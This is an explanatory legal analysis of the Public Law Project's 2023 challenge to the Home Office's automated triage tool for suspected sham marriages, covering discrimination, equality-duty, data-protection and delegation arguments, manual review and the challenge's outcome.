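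Open Rights Group reported in 2026 that two AI tools used in asylum cases, like the triage tool, had no ATRS record. The Home Office had also refused to release the prompt, or written instructions, for one of them. Chiusi, whose report the group published in October 2026, writes that AI in the immigration system operates in "near-total secrecy". He says that officials routinely cite national security to block freedom of information requests and redact documents, and that in at least one case the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings.

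Open Rights Group is not a neutral observer, because it wants to ban AI from immigration decisions, but PLP's experience supports its complaint about redactions. Chiusi wants a reliable public list of the AI tools that government uses, stronger freedom of information laws and a tighter definition of national security. The tighter definition would not have helped PLP, because the Home Office withheld the criteria to protect crime prevention and immigration control.

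## What did the 2023 legal challenge argue, and what did it change?

Public Law Project (PLP) argued that the triage tool discriminated by nationality and that the Home Office had not checked it properly or been open about it. PLP also argued that the tool might be making decisions that belonged to the Home Secretary. The Home Office revealed in its reply that officials now reviewed every case the tool marked as a fail. The tool stayed in use, and PLP does not appear to have taken the case to court.

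Public Law Project (PLP) sent its pre-action letter on 16 February 2023 and announced the challenge the next day, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public Law Project announces legal challenge against Home Office algorithm*. The usual protocol gives a public body 14 days to answer such a letter. PLP said it hoped to avoid litigation and had asked the Home Office to consider alternative dispute resolution, which usually means mediation.

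The department did not comment publicly on the claims in the letter. Carey, reporting for Local Government Lawyer, quoted a spokesperson who said that the department took abuse of the partner routes "very seriously" and would act against people in sham marriages. PLP had never suggested that it should ignore sham marriages, so the statement did not address the grounds of the challenge.

### Nationality discrimination

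The graph of fail rates gave PLP a strong start on indirect discrimination. The Home Office would then have had to justify the tool's effects, a test that courts usually break down into four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough?
2. Does the practice help to achieve it?
3. Would a less harmful practice do the job?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm?

The Home Office would easily have passed the first test. For the second, it needed figures showing that couples who failed the triage were in sham marriages more often than couples who passed, and PLP said that no public document contained any justification. The third would have been awkward because the Home Office wanted to keep its criteria secret, and a court might have asked whether dropping one of them would narrow the gap between nationalities without missing many more sham marriages. The Home Office could have tested this by retraining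 the model without each criterion in turn and comparing the results.

The Home Office's best answer was that failing triage does little harm if an official then reviews the case and drops it. A couple cleared this way can marry on time and may never know they failed. But PLP doubted that every couple who failed got a review.

PLP also said that the Home Office needed a minister's authority to profile by nationality and had apparently never sought it. Under the Equality Act 2010, a public body normally cannot justify direct discrimination by nationality, but Schedule 3 makes an exception for immigration functions if a minister acts personally or has authorised officials to discriminate in a particular kind of case.

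The Home Office says that nationality is not one of the tool's inputs. If that is right, there was no direct use of nationality for a minister to authorise, and PLP had to rely on indirect discrimination. If nationality had been an input, the lack of an authorisation could have decided the case. It still mattered for indirect discrimination, because the exception arguably covers that too. Without an authorisation, the department had to justify the tool's effects in the ordinary way.

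Four months after the letter, the Home Office issued a new version of its statutory guidance, which lists a clarification about ministerial authorisation among its changes. Under the new version, the department would consider whether it needed an authorisation if a review suggested that using nationality would improve the risk profiles. The timing suggests that the Home Office was responding to PLP, but it gave no reason for the change.

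### The equality duty and the *Bridges* case

PLP also argued that the Home Office had not complied with the public sector equality duty (PSED), which PLP said the courts had made "more demanding when using novel digital systems". PLP did not name a case in its announcement, but the obvious one is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020.

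Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition. Cameras scanned people's faces in public places in Cardiff, and software compared them with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal found that the police had breached the PSED because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities, even though there was no clear evidence that it was. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court understood why, but held that this did not help the police meet their duty, which they could not delegate.

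The police also pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court thought this was an important safeguard, but not enough to satisfy the duty, partly because people make mistakes too. The Home Office would therefore have struggled to defend its equality assessment by citing manual review.

In other respects the Home Office was better placed than the police. It had access to its own training data, had written an equality impact assessment (EIA) and had compared fail rates by nationality. But it denied that the disparity was in itself indirect discrimination and, as far as the released document shows, did not investigate further. A court might well have said that it should have checked how many of the flagged couples were genuine.

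Part of PLP's argument was weak, however. PLP complained that the Home Office had not taken steps to advance equality of opportunity, but Schedule 18 to the Equality Act removes that part of the equality duty for immigration functions when the characteristic is nationality. The department still had to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, which was enough for an argument based on *Bridges*.

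### Transparency under data protection law

PLP said secrecy about the tool broke the transparency rules in the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its legal director, Ariane Adam, said couples could have their weddings delayed "without even being told that a machine was involved".

Under the GDPR, organisations must generally be open about how they use personal data, whether or not a person reviews the results. They must also explain the logic of a decision if it is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect.

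The Home Office could reply that the further duty did not apply. Two weeks before the letter, the First-tier Tribunal had said that the process was "not solely automated" and that couples were affected by the outcome of the investigation, not the triage. But the investigation itself affects couples, because it delays the wedding by six weeks before anyone has decided whether the relationship is genuine. The tribunal also described the outcome of triage as "to investigate (red) or not (green)", which was what worried PLP.

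The department's other defence was that data protection law has exemptions for crime prevention and immigration control. These apply only to the extent that openness would be likely to cause harm. They might justify keeping the criteria secret, but it is hard to see how they could justify concealing the tool's existence, which the press had already reported. Telling a couple in the investigation letter that an automated tool had helped to select them would not help anyone evade the tool. The Court of Appeal had also ruled against the original version of the immigration exemption in 2021, and the High Court ruled against its replacement in March 2023.

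### Who decides to investigate?

PLP's remaining grounds depended on whether an official reviewed every fail before an investigation began, which PLP did not know. According to the Legal Action Group article, the EIA seemed to indicate that this did not always happen. PLP had also reported in 2021 that a red rating meant the Home Office should investigate the couple. PLP therefore argued in its letter that the system would be unlawful if some fails had no manual review.

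One reason was that the Home Office would be breaking its own policy, which a public body may do only for good reason. Richmond Chambers' *Investigation of marriages under the Immigration Act 2014* quotes the statutory guidance of March 2015, which required officials to decide "on a case-by-case basis" four years before the present tool. The department's separate guidance for enforcement staff described an extension as the automatic result of a fail. But section 48 of the Immigration Act 2014 requires officials to have regard to the statutory guidance, so a conflicting staff manual would have been a weak reason for breaking the policy.

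The other reason was that section 48 gives the decision to the Secretary of State. Under a long-standing rule known as the *Carltona* principle, officials can take such decisions in a minister's name, but the rule is about officials, not software. Parliament has expressly authorised computers to make certain benefits decisions, in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, but section 48 contains no similar provision.

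The Home Office could have argued that an official is entitled to rely on a computer's output, just as a police officer can rely on a briefing. A fail would be a good reason for suspicion if half of all fails turned out to be shams, but a much weaker one if the figure were closer to one in eleven. Either way, the argument applies only if an official thought about the result before accepting it.

### What the Home Office revealed

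The correspondence revealed that the Home Office had cut the number of criteria from eight to six and, since at least the end of 2021, had required an official to review every fail.

According to the Legal Action Group article, it was unclear whether the age gap and shared travel were still among the criteria. The change in criteria made PLP's best evidence less useful, because the graph in the EIA described the version with eight criteria. The Home Office could now say that nobody had shown a disparity in the current tool. But the equality duty is continuing, so the change also gave the Home Office a reason to reassess the tool's effects. The article mentions no new assessment.

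The answer on manual review largely resolved the policy and delegation grounds for new cases. It did not cover what had happened to couples who failed triage between April 2019 and the end of 2021. Most of them were too late to bring a challenge, because a claimant must normally start a judicial review promptly and within three months at most. A requirement for manual review also does not prove that staff carried one out every time.

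### When did the guidance change?

The Upper Tribunal quotes staff guidance from 30 December 2021 that describes an automatic extension after a fail, although manual review was supposedly mandatory at the time. Either the guidance was out of date or manual review was less firmly established than the department later suggested.

The milder wording, which makes an extension depend on a decision maker's scrutiny, was in place by the time the Home Office published version 8.0 on 22 June 2023.

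The wording could have changed before or after PLP's letter. The update log for UK Visas and Immigration and Immigration Enforcement's *Powers and operational procedure* (2016), the web page that carries the guidance, shows a revision on 28 December 2022, seven weeks before the letter. Version 8.0's list of changes does not include the new wording, which suggests it came from the December revision, though such lists can be incomplete. If the new wording dates from December, the letter cannot have caused it. PLP's earlier information requests might have prompted it, but no source credits PLP.

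openDemocracy reports that the Home Office agreed to ensure there was a "human in the loop", without saying when. This may well be the manual review described in the correspondence. If so, PLP won confirmation of a safeguard that, by the department's account, had been in place for over a year.

### How much can a reviewer correct?

People tend to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, even when they have contrary information, a tendency researchers call automation bias. An official who opens a file already marked "fail" may look for reasons to agree with that rating, and a random forest's results have no simple explanation that the official could check. The official also needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion, which is a low legal threshold.

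The official may have little other information when deciding whether to investigate. Richmond Chambers pointed out that neither the 2014 Act nor the 2015 guidance gave couples a procedure for sending in evidence before that decision. Officials would apparently have to consider any evidence a couple did send, but few couples would think to defend themselves against a suspicion they had not heard about.

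Even a careful reviewer might not reduce the disparity between nationalities. Suppose the tool fails 200 of 1,000 couples in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another. If reviewers clear half the fails in each group, 100 and 50 couples remain, and the first group is still twice as likely to face an investigation. To reduce the disparity, reviewers would have to clear a larger share of the fails in the first group than in the second, which is difficult unless they know where the tool goes wrong.

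It would help to know how often officials overrule a fail. If they almost never do, that would suggest either that the tool is very accurate or that they are accepting its results without proper scrutiny. A trial in which reviewers did not know the tool's results would help show which.

### The 2025 rules on automated decisions

Whether a person really reviews a decision or just rubber-stamps it now matters more in data protection law. Article 22 of the UK GDPR used to generally bar organisations from making significant decisions by solely automated means, unless a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule, and since February 2026 organisations can generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain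 for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, but nationality alone does not count as sensitive.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". An official who approved every fail without thinking would presumably not meet that standard, so the couple would be entitled to the safeguards. If the official considers the case properly, these rules do not apply. The Act does not amend section 48, so the Home Office still needs reasonable grounds for suspicion and cannot use the new rules to drop manual review.

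### How the challenge ended

There is no sign that PLP issued a claim, that a court ruled on any of its grounds or that the two sides announced a settlement. The Legal Action Group article goes straight from the correspondence to the lessons of the case. A private settlement is possible, but PLP also had good reasons to stop. The reply had undercut two of PLP's grounds, and PLP's nationality figures described an older version of the tool.

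A challenge to another Home Office algorithm had achieved more in 2020. The visa streaming tool graded applications red, amber or green, and openly used nationality to do so. As with the marriage tool, officials made the final decisions, but the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a campaign group, argued that the colours influenced those decisions. The department withdrew the tool that August, before the case reached a full hearing, and promised to redesign the process, but did not accept that it had broken the law. The campaigners could challenge the admitted use of nationality, whereas PLP had to rely on a badly labelled graph and a mostly redacted list of criteria.
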